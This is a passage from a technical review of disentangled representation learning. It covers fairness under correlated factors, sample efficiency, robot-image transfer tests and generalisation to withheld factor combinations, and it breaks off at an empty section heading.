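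### When the sensitive factor and the target are correlated

Even a predictor that is always right can violate demographic parity if the two factors are correlated. If 60% of the women and 40% of the men in a photo collection are smiling, a predictor that makes no mistakes has an unfairness of 10%, and it can reach parity only by making errors. Equalised odds avoids this conflict by comparing only people with the same true label. The predictor must label smiling women and smiling men as "smiling" equally often, and must do the same for unsmiling women and unsmiling men.

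Correlation in the training data also affects the learned representations. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, 2020) found that unfairness rose with the strength of this correlation, and that weak supervision with image pairs reduced the unfairness.

Recent methods no longer aim to separate correlated factors completely. *CAD-VAE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides the code into four parts, which hold information about the target only, the sensitive attribute only, both, and neither. A moustache, for instance, is related both to sex and to whether people rate a face as attractive, so it belongs in the shared part. During training, one extra classifier is trained to predict the target from the sensitive part, and another to predict the sensitive attribute from the target part. The encoder learns to make both predictions as uncertain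 as possible.

On four datasets, including two of human faces, CAD-VAE had the smallest violation of equalised odds among seven methods. When it predicted smiles in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, its violation was 0.021 and its accuracy 92.3%, compared with 0.034 and 91.8% for FADES, an earlier method that also uses a shared part. On every dataset, however, at least one other method had a smaller violation of demographic parity. FairDisCo had the smallest on CelebA, 0.051 against 0.112 for CAD-VAE, but its accuracy was only 83.9%. These results are consistent with the conflict between demographic parity and accuracy in correlated data.

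*FairDRL-ST* (2025) uses a similar division to predict how people move around. One part of the code has to encode the sensitive attributes, and training penalises the other part for revealing them. Like CAD-VAE, the method needs labels for the sensitive attributes, so its results don't directly test the 2019 finding, which was about encoders trained without such labels.

### Two opposite findings on sample efficiency

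Disentanglement is also expected to let downstream models learn from fewer labelled examples. Locatello and colleagues tested this in the 2018 survey with a simple task, predicting the true factors from the learned representation. They defined a model's statistical efficiency as its average accuracy with 100 labelled samples divided by its average accuracy with 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores were not reliably more efficient.

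The ratio can be misleading because it does not measure how accurate the predictions are. Suppose one code gives 80% accuracy with 100 labels and 100% with 10,000, while another gives 45% and 50%. The second has the higher efficiency, 0.90 against 0.80, although the first is far more accurate with either number of labels. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, the longer version of the 2018 survey, notes that the score differs from sample complexity in learning theory, the number of examples needed to reach a given accuracy.

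Researchers still use the ratio. *Disentangling Disentangled Representations* (2024) used it to evaluate DyGA, a diffusion-based method. In *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026), a newer method kept 89.0% of its reference accuracy on Shapes3D with 100 labels, while DyGA kept 86.3%. The ratios alone do not show which method was more accurate with 100 labels.

The main evidence for disentanglement comes from van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* They built puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of images with the last one missing, and the model must choose it from six candidates.

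In every puzzle, one to three factors stay constant along each row. For example, the objects might be red in the first row, blue in the second and green in the third, while shape and size vary freely, so the missing object must be green. The researchers made the wrong candidates hard to rule out by starting from the correct answer and changing one of the constant factors, along with the factors that were free to vary. A model therefore has to identify which factors matter in each puzzle, rather than learn that green is usually right.

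Van Steenkiste and colleagues trained 360 VAE encoders on images from two datasets, and ten reasoning models on the codes from each encoder, for a total of 3,600. The reasoning model was a Wild Relation Network, which inserts a candidate into the grid, compares every pair of images and adds up the results:

score(a) = f( Σᵢⱼ g(eᵢ, eⱼ) )

Here the e's are the embeddings of the eight given images and the candidate a, and f and g are small neural networks. The model chooses the candidate with the highest score.

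During the first 20,000 training steps, disentanglement predicted accuracy on the puzzles well. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores, which measure what happens to the code when one factor stays fixed and the others vary, correlated most strongly with accuracy, and DCI correlated slightly less. By 100,000 steps, none of the disentanglement scores correlated strongly with accuracy, and the encoder's reconstruction error predicted it better. A network with enough examples can apparently learn to use an entangled code, but it cannot recover information that the encoder has discarded.

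"Few samples" has an unusual meaning in this study. Each training step used 32 new puzzles, so 20,000 steps amount to 640,000 puzzles, each labelled with the correct answer. The study found that a disentangled code speeds up learning when the supply of labelled examples is unlimited, which does not show that it would help someone who had only 100 labels.

Later experiments found the same early advantage. Locatello and colleagues (2020), in their study of image pairs, repeated the puzzles with weakly supervised encoders. Encoders with a lower training loss gave better results, but again only when the reasoning model had seen relatively few puzzles. Estermann and Wattenhofer (2023), in *DAVA*, ran a smaller version with 60 encoders per dataset and 6,000 training steps, and disentanglement scores again correlated with accuracy. They also introduced a label-free score based on whether a classifier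 can distinguish the decoder's ordinary reconstructions from images decoded after sampling each code dimension independently. This score predicted puzzle accuracy about as well as scores that use the true factors, which could make it easier to choose a good encoder.

The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. Reading off one factor requires only that the predictor find that factor in the code. To solve a puzzle, the network must discover which factors stay constant across several images, which is easier if each factor has its own dimension. Van Steenkiste and colleagues describe their result as complementary to the earlier one for this reason. The type of downstream model may also matter. *Synergies Between Disentanglement and Sparsity* reports evidence that disentangled codes improve generalisation when the predictor is sparse, meaning it uses only a few dimensions.

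### Informative codes without disentanglement

The encoders in the puzzle study were all VAEs. In *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks*, Nai, Wen and colleagues (2024) repeated the study with 360 VAEs and 360 encoders trained by BYOL, a method that teaches an encoder to give similar codes to two altered copies of the same image. Nothing in BYOL encourages disentanglement. For each encoder, they trained five relation networks and five transformers, 7,200 reasoning models in total. The table shows the average accuracy for the best encoder of each kind.

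| Dataset | Reasoning model | Best VAE | Best BYOL encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | Relation network | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| Shapes3D | Transformer | 87.0% | 88.0% |
| Abstract dSprites | Relation network | 68.7% | 72.2% |
| Abstract dSprites | Transformer | 66.4% | 78.1% |

BYOL was ahead in every row, although some differences are small compared with the variation between reasoning models. On Shapes3D, the best VAEs scored 0.60 and 0.68 on a disentanglement measure suited to codes of different sizes, while the best BYOL encoders scored 0.13 and 0.12. The task therefore did not require a well-disentangled code, even after at most 10,000 training steps, when such a code should have helped most.

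Nai and colleagues found that informativeness predicted success better than disentanglement did. They measured informativeness by how accurately a linear model could predict the factors from the code. Among encoders with closely matched informativeness, disentanglement added little. They argue that the 2019 study missed this because it underestimated how well linear models could predict the factors.

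Informativeness measured with a linear model still depends partly on the code's format, because a linear model can extract only information that the code presents in a simple form. The linearly mixed code that Eastwood and colleagues considered, for example, is perfectly informative despite its DCI score of 0. The results of Nai and colleagues suggest that such a code may be as useful for the puzzles as a disentangled one. They do not establish whether disentanglement is a practical way to make a VAE's code more informative.

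### Limits of correlational surveys

A correlation across models does not establish that disentanglement caused the better results. The scores partly depend on how much information a code contains. Suppose a two-dimensional code should hold shape and colour, but a strong penalty has removed the colour, leaving only shape in the first dimension and only noise in the second. A predictor of colour has no signal to use and may rely equally on both dimensions. The DCI score then falls from 1 to 0.31, even though no dimension mixes two factors. The code will also do badly at any task that involves colour. A survey with many such models would find that DCI predicts success, even though the missing information caused the failures. Locatello and colleagues raised this possibility in 2018, as did van Steenkiste and colleagues a year later.

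The correlation also depends on which models the researchers include. Locatello and colleagues warn in the fairness study that other methods or settings might have produced a different relationship. Training many models does not remove this limitation, because all 12,600 were VAEs with the same architecture. Adding BYOL encoders changed the conclusion about the puzzles, but the fairness study had no BYOL encoders.

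A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of an effect. If three models have disentanglement scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and accuracies of 81.0%, 81.1% and 81.2%, the rank correlation is 1, but the gain in accuracy is negligible. To isolate the effect of disentanglement, researchers would have to change the format of a code while keeping its information the same, for example by rotating a disentangled code and training new downstream models on the rotated version.

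In all the main surveys, the training and test images came from the same distribution. There are about 10¹⁴⁴ possible puzzles, so a model will almost never see the same one twice, but the individual images in a new puzzle show combinations of factors that the encoder could already have seen in training. The predictors in the fairness study were not tested on withheld combinations either. On the grid of shapes and colours, this is like training on all fifteen cells. Fair predictions and fast learning under these conditions are therefore not evidence that the encoder would represent a blue cube correctly if training had left blue cubes out.

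## Why standard VAEs failed on robot images, and when disentanglement predicted transfer

The surveys of thousands of models used small pictures of simple objects and tested each code on images like those in training. Dittadi and colleagues used more complicated robot images to examine first whether VAEs could learn disentangled codes from them, and then whether such codes helped a predictor when the test images differed from the training images.

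### One million images of a finger and a cube

The images show a robot finger with three joints and a single cube in a bowl-shaped arena. Seven factors determine each image: the three joint angles, the cube's position along two axes, its rotation and its hue. Of the roughly 2.9 billion possible combinations, only about 1.5 billion are feasible, because the finger cannot pass through the cube or the floor. This makes the factors partly correlated. For example, when the upper joints bring the finger close to the floor, some angles of the lower joint become impossible.

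The researchers simulated one million scenes, or 0.065% of the feasible ones, whereas earlier studies trained on every combination in their datasets. The images have four times as many pixels as usual (128 by 128 instead of 64 by 64). The finger can hide almost the whole cube, and the cube can hide the fingertip. The researchers also took 1,809 photographs of a real version of the arena from the same viewpoint and recorded all seven factors for each.

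### Too small a network

Earlier disentanglement studies typically used encoders and decoders with four convolutional layers and two fully connected layers. When Dittadi and colleagues trained models with this architecture on the robot images, none captured all seven factors correctly or produced good reconstructions. The models had the most trouble with the cube's rotation and the angle of the lower joint, probably because these factors change few pixels and so have little effect on the reconstruction error.

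A larger network solved this problem. Its encoder has 23 convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and its decoder mirrors the encoder. The network has about 16.3 million parameters, more than 20 times as many as the standard architecture. Most of the layers belong to residual blocks, which add a correction to their input. A learned multiplier scales each correction and starts at zero, so every block initially passes its input on unchanged. This kept early training stable, which can be difficult in deep networks of this kind. Most models trained with this architecture reconstructed every part of the scene, including heavily hidden cubes.

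The small network's failure was therefore a loss of information, which would have mattered whatever the format of the code.

### Disentanglement only under weak supervision

With the larger network, Dittadi and colleagues trained 1,080 beta-VAEs, using ten random seeds for each of 108 settings. The settings varied the penalty strength β (1, 2 or 4), the number of code dimensions (10, 25 or 50), how gradually the penalty took effect, and whether the training images contained added noise. Half of the models learned from single images without supervision, and the other half from 500,000 pairs in which the two images differed in exactly one factor.

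None of the unsupervised models disentangled the factors, as expected from the impossibility theorem. Of the weakly supervised models, 29% had a DCI score above 0.99, and the best reached 0.9989. According to Dittadi, almost all the unsupervised models had lower DCI scores than any of the weakly supervised ones. When weakly supervised models fell short, typically a strong penalty had made them drop the cube's rotation, but the factors they kept were often still separate. Finding a suitable penalty is difficult for VAEs in general. Estermann and Wattenhofer found that a strength that works well on one dataset may work poorly on another.

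The robot images therefore exposed two problems. The standard network lost information, which a larger network fixed, but the larger network still mixed the factors, and only weak supervision fixed that. Later papers tend to describe a single, general failure. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) states that VAEs succeed on data with well-separated factors and fail in more complex settings, such as those with dependent factors. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) calls learning a disentangled code directly from the pixels of high-dimensional images "fundamentally challenging". The robot images have dependent factors and far more detail than earlier benchmarks, yet VAEs disentangled them almost perfectly when they had enough capacity and suitable training pairs.

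However, this success comes from only one simulated scene. A simulator can easily change one factor while holding the other six fixed, which rarely happens in ordinary video.

Weak supervision also made it possible to choose a disentangled model without labels, using reconstruction error alone, because weakly supervised models with a lower error tended to have higher DCI scores.

### Five tests with new colours and real photographs

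Dittadi and colleagues then tested whether disentanglement helped downstream models generalise to images unlike their training images. They had randomly chosen eight of the twelve hues for training the encoders: 0° (red), 120°, 150°, 180°, 210°, 270°, 300° and 330° on the colour wheel. No encoder was trained on the other four: 30° (orange), 60° (yellow), 90° (yellow-green) and 240° (blue).

For each encoder, the researchers used the codes of 10,000 images to train separate predictors for the six factors other than hue. This tested whether predictions of those factors stayed accurate when the colour was new. The researchers report results for gradient-boosted trees and for a neural network with two hidden layers. They scaled every factor to the range from 0 to 1 and averaged the absolute errors over the six factors.

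| Predictor's training images | Test images | Encoder trained on such images? | Link between disentanglement and low error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cubes only | The seven other encoder hues | Yes | Strong for trees, mild for networks |
| Four highest hues (210° to 330°) | Four lowest hues (0° to 180°) | Yes | Strong for trees, mild for networks |
| Every second encoder hue | The four hues in between | Yes | Strong for trees, mild for networks |
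| All eight encoder hues | Orange, yellow, yellow-green and blue | No | Weaker for trees, none for networks |
| All eight encoder hues | Real photographs | No | Minor at best |

The researchers call the second test extrapolation and the third interpolation. But hue is circular, so red at 0° is only 30° from the training hue at 330°, which makes the second test less of an extrapolation than its name suggests.

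In the first three tests, the best disentangled encoders gave very low errors in absolute terms, except with one neural network that seemed to overfit. Neural networks in general benefited only when disentanglement was very high. Dittadi reports that they reliably reached a low error when the code separated the factors perfectly, but that their errors varied considerably when it did not. Dittadi suggests this may be because, when the answer depends on a single input, training easily finds the right solution, which is to use that input and ignore the others, including the one that will change in the test.

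These correlations do not isolate the effect of disentanglement. Nearly all the unsupervised encoders scored lower than the weakly supervised ones, so comparing high and low scores also compares two training methods. Missing information may also explain part of the correlations, as in the earlier surveys, because many of the imperfect weakly supervised encoders had lost the cube's rotation.

### Why trees favour axis-aligned codes

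A decision tree applies a series of tests, each to one dimension of the code, such as whether the third number is greater than 0.4. This suits an axis-aligned code, in which each factor has its own dimension. For example, a tree can classify the cube as being in the left or right half of the arena with one test on the dimension for horizontal position.

Now suppose the code mixes position and colour, so that the cube is on the right whenever u₁ + u₂ is positive. If these two dimensions each range from −1 to 1, the boundary between left and right is a diagonal line across a square. A tree can only make vertical and horizontal cuts, so it must approximate the diagonal with a staircase. Dividing the square into ten columns with one threshold in each takes 19 cuts and still misclassifies 2.5% of the square. A neural network can add the two dimensions in its first layer and draw the diagonal directly.

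A staircase also predicts poorly outside the training data. In the mixed code, a new colour shifts both dimensions, which can move the cube's code to a region where the tree has no steps. The tree then repeats its answer from the nearest region covered by the training data. An axis-aligned code avoids this because the position dimension stays the same when the colour changes.

Boosted trees combine many small trees and can approximate a function in fine steps, but this takes more data. Trees' preference for axis-aligned codes also affects the DCI score, which researchers usually compute from tree-based predictors, so the score and the trees' transfer errors should agree to some extent. The milder results for neural networks probably better indicate how much a typical downstream model would gain.

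### When the encoder is out of distribution

The last two tests used images unlike any the encoder had trained on. Disentanglement mattered much less in these tests, because a perfect separation of factors in training did not carry over to the new images. When the cube had an unseen colour, the models always reconstructed it in one of the training colours. That alone would not harm predictions of the other factors, but models trained without noise often got the cube's rotation wrong too, however disentangled they were.

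Dittadi gives yellow as an example of a colour that was too unfamiliar for the encoder. This fits the spacing of the hues, since yellow is 60° from the nearest training hue on either side, while orange, yellow-green and blue are each 30° from the nearest one.

Adding noise to the encoder's training images helped considerably more. The noise combined random variation in every pixel with broad grey blotches, made by stretching an 8 by 8 grid of random values over the image. It clearly reduced errors in both tests where the encoder was out of distribution, but had no effect in the other three, which didn't require the encoder to handle anything new. This is what one would expect if the noise made the encoder itself more robust.

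With noise, the average error for the cube's position in real photographs was below 5% of its range on each axis, or about one centimetre. The researchers had designed the blotchy noise by eye to resemble the uneven lighting in the photographs, so the low error partly reflects their knowledge of the test images. But the same noise also helped with unseen colours in simulation, which it had not been designed for.

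In the robot tests, disentanglement predicted generalisation when only the predictor was out of distribution, but not when the encoder was. Summaries can easily omit this difference. Estermann and Wattenhofer, for instance, cite two other studies for the conclusion that disentanglement does not improve out-of-distribution generalisation. Often only the predictor is out of distribution in practice, because an encoder may train on a large unlabelled collection while labels exist for only a narrow part of it.

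### How correlations enter the code

The robot's factors were correlated because of collisions, which the researchers couldn't vary. Träuble and colleagues studied correlation under controlled conditions, training 4,260 models on altered versions of three standard datasets. In each version, they made two factors rise and fall together while the others varied independently. They drew the two factors from the distribution

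p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp( −(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ² )

Here α matches the scales of the two factors, and σ sets how far they can deviate from a straight line, so a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. The researchers used σ values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, measured relative to the factors' range, and also trained models on uncorrelated data.

Correlation between the factors provably makes it harder to learn a disentangled code without supervision. When the factors are independent, many codes fit the data perfectly, and the difficulty is selecting a disentangled one. If the factors are correlated, however, a VAE whose prior treats the code dimensions as independent can fit the data perfectly only if its code is entangled.

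The researchers' example of body height and foot length shows why. Suppose both follow standard normal distributions with a correlation of 0.8. If a model gives each its own dimension and then draws the dimensions independently, it will produce many tall people with tiny feet, who are rare in the data. The model can avoid this with two different dimensions:

s = (height + foot length)/√2 and d = (height − foot length)/√2

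These are uncorrelated, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2, so after rescaling they match the independent prior exactly. The first dimension describes overall size and the second describes how unusual a person's proportions are. Both change when only the feet grow. The trained models typically behaved this way when the factors were strongly correlated, with one dimension following the line along which the factors varied together and another following the smaller deviations from it.

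When Dittadi and colleagues varied one dimension of a highly disentangled code in the robot study, some of the decoded images showed the finger passing through the cube or the floor. This may be because a model that controls each factor separately can produce combinations that never occur in the data, including physically impossible ones.

Träuble and colleagues measured the effect by calculating how hard it was to separate each pair of factors in the code. Higher scores in the table mean more entanglement.

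| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Typical other pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two movements of a robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

Entanglement rose with correlation on all three datasets, but the effect was large only on Shapes3D. Disentanglement scores averaged over all factors did not show the problem, because a single entangled pair of factors changes them little.

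An entangled code can still represent new combinations. The Shapes3D model with the highest DCI score at the strongest correlation accurately reconstructed combinations of size and viewing angle that had zero probability in training. The codes for these combinations extended the regular grid formed by the training codes. The evidence is a few images and plots, but it suggests that the encoder had learned more about the two factors than its mixed dimensions would imply.

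### Repairing the code with labels or pairs

Träuble and colleagues tested two ways to separate the correlated factors. The first uses a few labels after training. A tree-based predictor identifies the two code dimensions that matter most for the correlated factors, and a linear regression predicts the factors' true values from those dimensions. The predictions then replace the two dimensions in the code.

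On Shapes3D, 100 labels reduced the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17 at the strongest correlation, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at the next strongest. 10,000 labels barely improved on this. At the strongest correlation, the pair remained about twice as entangled as a typical pair. The method can also fail if the correlation has spread over more than two dimensions, or if a factor such as colour has no natural order. Replacing the linear regression with a small neural network helps in these cases.

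The second method is the same weak supervision that worked on the robot images. Each training pair differed in one factor, and the researchers chose its new value to fit the correlation. If viewing angle and size were strongly correlated, for example, the size could change only slightly while the angle stayed fixed. The models still became much more disentangled, and often reached a perfect DCI score at every level of correlation.

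Small changes can be enough because even a slight change in foot length alone alters both s and d. The pairs therefore rule out this code, as they do a rotated one.

### Later attempts on complex images

Work from 2025 and 2026 has only partly fixed the original failure. Unsupervised methods have become better at disentangling simulated images. For example, the method in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* scored higher on disentanglement than representative earlier methods on several standard datasets.

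Simon and colleagues offer a theory of when unsupervised learning can succeed. They assume that any two factors change the image in orthogonal directions, meaning that the dot product of their pixel changes is zero. Factors that affect separate sets of pixels always satisfy this. If every combination of factor values is also possible and some technical conditions hold, the images determine the factors, even when the factors are correlated. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which only rules out success without such assumptions.

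They also argue that VAEs disentangle partly because the encoder gives each code dimension a separate bell curve, which pushes the model towards orthogonal changes. When they replaced these curves with a more flexible distribution, the average DCI score of a beta-VAE fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D and from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites. The objective still encouraged independent dimensions, so independence alone cannot explain disentanglement in VAEs.

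The theory does not cover the robot images because collisions rule out almost half of all combinations. The assumption of orthogonal changes is also doubtful, since the upper and lower joints both move the fingertip and so affect some of the same pixels.

Results on more realistic scenes are much weaker. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used detailed simulations of physical processes, robots, traffic and people indoors to test methods for causal representation learning. These methods try to recover factors that may influence one another, often using extra information about how the data arose. The main measure was the mean correlation coefficient, which pairs each true factor with a different code dimension and averages the strengths of their correlations, so a perfect score is 1.

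On three physical scenes, the best method averaged 0.58, while an encoder trained on the true factors reached 0.99. One contrastive method scored only 0.43, even though a predictor using its whole code explained 97% of the variation in the factors. As with the larger network on the robot images, the code contained the information but mixed the factors together. This method aims to recover groups of factors, so its low score for individual factors is less surprising. On robot videos, none of five methods exceeded 0.25. Chen and colleagues point out that the scenes did not meet all the methods' assumptions, and the best method improved on one scene when they supplied the variety of data it requires.

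Recovering the underlying factors can be difficult even in a very simple physical system. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) tested three causal methods on images from a camera pointed down a tunnel at a light through two rotating polarising filters. The only factors are the levels of red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. A supervised network could predict all five from the images, but none of the causal methods consistently recovered them, although each had some extra information, such as which factor the experimenters had altered.

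One of the three methods scored 0.285 on the real images and 0.891 on simulated images with the same factors. The simulation differed mainly in leaving out the random noise of the real light and camera. Another method failed on both sets, so it did not fail mainly because the images were real. Gamella and colleagues could not rule out that a different architecture or more data would have helped. Neither they nor Chen and colleagues tested the pair-based VAE from the robot study, so their results don't show how well it would learn from photographs.

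Some recent work trains on features from a large pretrained image network instead of raw pixels. *Shortcut Invariance* trains a beta-VAE on such features to stop a classifier from relying on misleading cues. This also removes the need for the powerful decoder that made the robot models so large. On the CelebA photographs, accuracy for the worst-affected group rose from 47.2% with ordinary training to 81.1%. This accuracy doesn't measure whether the beta-VAE's code separates all the properties of a face.

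That would be difficult to measure in any case. Dittadi points out that CelebA has only qualitative labels, so the factors cannot be evaluated precisely. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) acknowledges that its method, like most earlier ones, assumes the target factors are known in advance, whereas in real data they may be unknown or much more complex.

The clearest success on real images had a more modest goal than giving every factor its own dimension. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) applied independent component analysis, a classical method that looks for statistically independent directions in data, to the codes of a large pretrained model for cell microscopy. This separated biological differences between cells from batch effects (technical differences between laboratory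 runs) and substantially improved generalisation in downstream tasks. Dividing a code into two broad kinds of variation is much easier than full disentanglement, but it may be enough when the main risk is a known nuisance such as a change of laboratory.

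## Tests on withheld combinations of factors

A withheld-combination test presents a model with two familiar values that never occurred together in training, which is the case that first made disentanglement attractive. Researchers remove every image with a chosen pairing of values, train on the rest, and test on the images they removed. The robot tests did not cover this case, because they gave the encoder either familiar kinds of image or colours that were new to it.

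### One bin in 243, or every square on the right

The result of such a test depends heavily on which combinations the researchers withhold. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) compared an easy and a hard version of the test on dSprites, a set of 737,280 black-and-white images. Each image shows one square, ellipse or heart, and the shapes vary in size, rotation and position.

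The easy version divided each of the five factors into three bins, giving 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and removed the one containing small ellipses in one corner within one range of rotations. If the bins are equal, that is about 3,000 images. The hard version removed every square in the right half of the picture. Since squares are a third of the shapes, that is a sixth of the dataset, or 122,880 images. Training still included squares on the left, and ellipses and hearts on the right.

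The two versions also differ in how similar the training images are to the withheld ones. In the easy version, the model has trained on the same small ellipse slightly further left or slightly more rotated. The nearest square in the hard version's training images may be half a picture away from its position in the withheld image.

The researchers trained ordinary VAEs, beta-VAEs, and FactorVAEs, which add a separate penalty on dependence among the code dimensions. The penalty strengths produced codes ranging from entangled to fairly well disentangled. All the models could reconstruct the missing ellipses, but none could reconstruct the squares on the right. Removing large squares or rotated squares instead gave very similar results, as did a hard version of the test on Shapes3D. The models also failed when training included no shapes on the right, but that tests extrapolation, which even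 a model that recombines familiar values perfectly could fail.

Disentanglement changed only the kind of mistake the models made. Entangled models tended to draw a blob in the right place, while more disentangled models drew a clean but wrong shape there, the most similar one they had seen in that position, such as an ellipse. In the easy version, the entangled models did slightly better because a strong penalty made some of the others draw small ellipses as circles.

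None of these codes was perfectly disentangled, so Montero and colleagues also trained a decoder without an encoder, giving it the true factor values as input. It had a lower average error on the withheld images than the other models, but it still didn't produce the missing combination. The average error can be low even when the shape is wrong, because a square and an ellipse of similar size overlap in most of their pixels.

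They concluded that all the models, entangled or not, generalise by overall similarity to the training images. That would explain why leaving out one bin causes no trouble but leaving out a sixth does.

### Separating encoder error from decoder error

A reconstruction can be wrong because the encoder gives the new image the wrong code, or because the decoder produces the wrong image from a correct code. *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments designed to distinguish these two errors.

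They first needed codes disentangled enough to show where a new image ought to land. For this they used an image composition task from the 2021 study. The model receives two images and an instruction that names one factor, and must copy that factor from the second image into the first. Given a heart at the top left, a square at the bottom right and the instruction "shape", it should draw a square at the top left. The model encodes both images and combines their codes z₁ and z₂:

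z_out = (1 − c) ⊙ z₁ + c ⊙ z₂

Here ⊙ is element-by-element multiplication, and c depends on the instruction. If c is 1 in one dimension and 0 in the others, the new code takes that dimension from the second image and everything else from the first. This gives the right picture only if that dimension encodes shape and nothing else, so the task strongly encourages disentanglement. The model also had to reconstruct both input images, so the researchers could test it as an ordinary autoencoder.

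The task worked as intended. One model trained without squares on the right had a DCI score above 0.9999. But its reconstruction error rose from 7.5 on training images to 367 on the withheld squares, where it typically drew the wrong shape in the right place.

The researchers then plotted the codes. For training images, the dimensions for shape and position formed a regular grid, with an empty area where the codes for squares on the right belonged. The codes for those squares were more scattered and had shifted towards combinations from training instead of filling the empty area. The encoder had therefore made a mistake before decoding began.

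Because the two networks had trained together, a poor decoder might still have caused the encoder's errors. Two further experiments tested this. In one, the researchers discarded the decoder and trained the encoder with labels to output the true factor values, which forces the output to be disentangled. In the other, they trained a decoder on all of dSprites, including squares on the right, then froze it and trained a new encoder with it on the reduced dataset. This decoder could already draw every combination, so any remaining errors had to come from the encoder. In both experiments, the encoder again misplaced the withheld combinations.

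The decoder can also be at fault. The 2021 decoder and the spot-drawing network of Liang and colleagues both failed when given perfect factors, without any encoder. Either half of an autoencoder can therefore fail by itself, so repairing only one will not be enough, as the proofs on object-centric autoencoders also imply.

### Factors that affect the same pixels

All these failures involved shape combined with another property of the same object. Montero and colleagues suspected that this mattered more than the number of missing images. They call two factors interactive if they jointly determine the same pixels, as shape and position do. The colours of a floor and a wall are not interactive, because each colour fills its own region. An encoder can read each colour from its own pixels without having to learn how the two combine.

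To test this, they withheld combinations of both kinds from Shapes3D and from MPI3D, a set of images of a robot arm holding an object. The table gives reconstruction errors for the most disentangled Wasserstein autoencoder in each case. This model is related to the VAE but requires only the overall distribution of codes to match the prior, not the distribution for each image. The shares of withheld images are calculated from the number of factor values.

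| Withheld combination | Same pixels? | Share withheld | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: pill shapes in cool colours | Yes | 1/8 | 5.9 | 214.4 |
| Shapes3D: warm floors with cool walls | No | about 1/16 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| MPI3D: cylinders in half of the arm's vertical-axis positions | Yes | 1/8 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| MPI3D: cylinders or spheres with a salmon background | No | 1/6 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

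On Shapes3D, the easier combination also removed fewer images, so the comparison is not quite fair. On MPI3D, however, the models did better on the combination that removed more images, which supports the explanation in terms of shared pixels. But not all models did well. A second Wasserstein autoencoder, with a different rule for combining codes, had an error of 32.9 on the withheld floors and walls, up from 5.9 in training.

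Models can handle withheld combinations even when the factors affect the same pixels. In another experiment, each image contained only a circle, whose two coordinates jointly determined every pixel. The researchers used a spatial broadcast decoder, which copies the code to every pixel along with that pixel's coordinates. When they withheld circles in a central patch, the error rose only from 116 to 158, and the encoder put the new circles in the right part of the code. When they withheld a corner instead, the error rose from 114 to 4,313. Familiar positions surround the central patch but not the corner, so the model could fill in the centre from all sides. When the images could contain either of two shapes and only one shape was withheld from the centre, the model failed there too.

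Two more elaborate VAEs did not solve the problem. One had discrete code dimensions, which seem better suited to shape, and the other represented each factor as a group of transformations. The next section describes tests of slot models on splits of this kind.

### Seventeen approaches on four splits

The Montero studies dealt almost entirely with autoencoders, so the failures might have been specific to that type of model. Schott and colleagues tested 17 approaches and trained more than 2,000 models. Four of the approaches aimed at disentanglement: the unsupervised beta-VAE and three weakly supervised methods. Ten were supervised networks with various architectures, and three were pretrained on ImageNet photographs. Every system had to output the factor values for an image, so the benchmark tested encoders. The disentanglement methods did this with a small network trained on the frozen code.

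Besides the composition, interpolation and extrapolation splits, there was a random split as a baseline. The score for each factor was

R² = 1 − MSE / σ²

where MSE is the mean squared error on the test images and σ² is the variance of the factor over the whole dataset. A perfect predictor scores 1, and always guessing the factor's average scores about 0.

In the composition split, the training set contains only images with at least one of a few chosen factor values. On Shapes3D, these are the first floor colour, wall colour, object colour and viewing angle. The other images, 68% of the dataset, are withheld for testing, and their combinations of values are new although each value occurs in training. However, no split withholds combinations of a shape with other properties.

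| Model | dSprites | Shapes3D | MPI3D photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-VAE | 0.04 | 1.00 | −0.06 |
| VAE trained on image pairs | 0.09 | 0.99 | −0.03 |
| Plain convolutional network | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Convolutional network with pixel coordinates | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| DenseNet | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.44 |

These are the R² scores on the composition split. The dSprites scores come from a version with rotations limited to 90 degrees, because a square looks the same after a quarter turn, so no model could tell the two orientations apart.

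The high scores on Shapes3D fit the explanation that networks struggle to generalise to new combinations of factors that affect the same pixels. The withheld combinations there mostly involve the colours of different surfaces, and Schott and colleagues point out that a network can identify each colour from a fixed spot in the image. On dSprites the withheld combinations involve position and rotation, which affect the same pixels. Both VAEs scored close to zero, but two supervised networks scored almost perfectly. An encoder can therefore learn to handle some new combinations of interacting factors, and architecture mattered far more here than an objective that favoured disentanglement.

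No model did well on MPI3D. Scores were similar on simulated versions of the scenes and on the photographs, so photographic noise was not the cause. The researchers suspect the three-dimensional rotations, which hide parts of the object. The VAE trained on pairs may have failed partly for reasons unrelated to new combinations. It scored only 0.65 even on the random split, where the larger supervised networks scored 1.00, and it had the standard small architecture, which lost information about the finger and cube in the robot study.

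### Errors that pull towards the average

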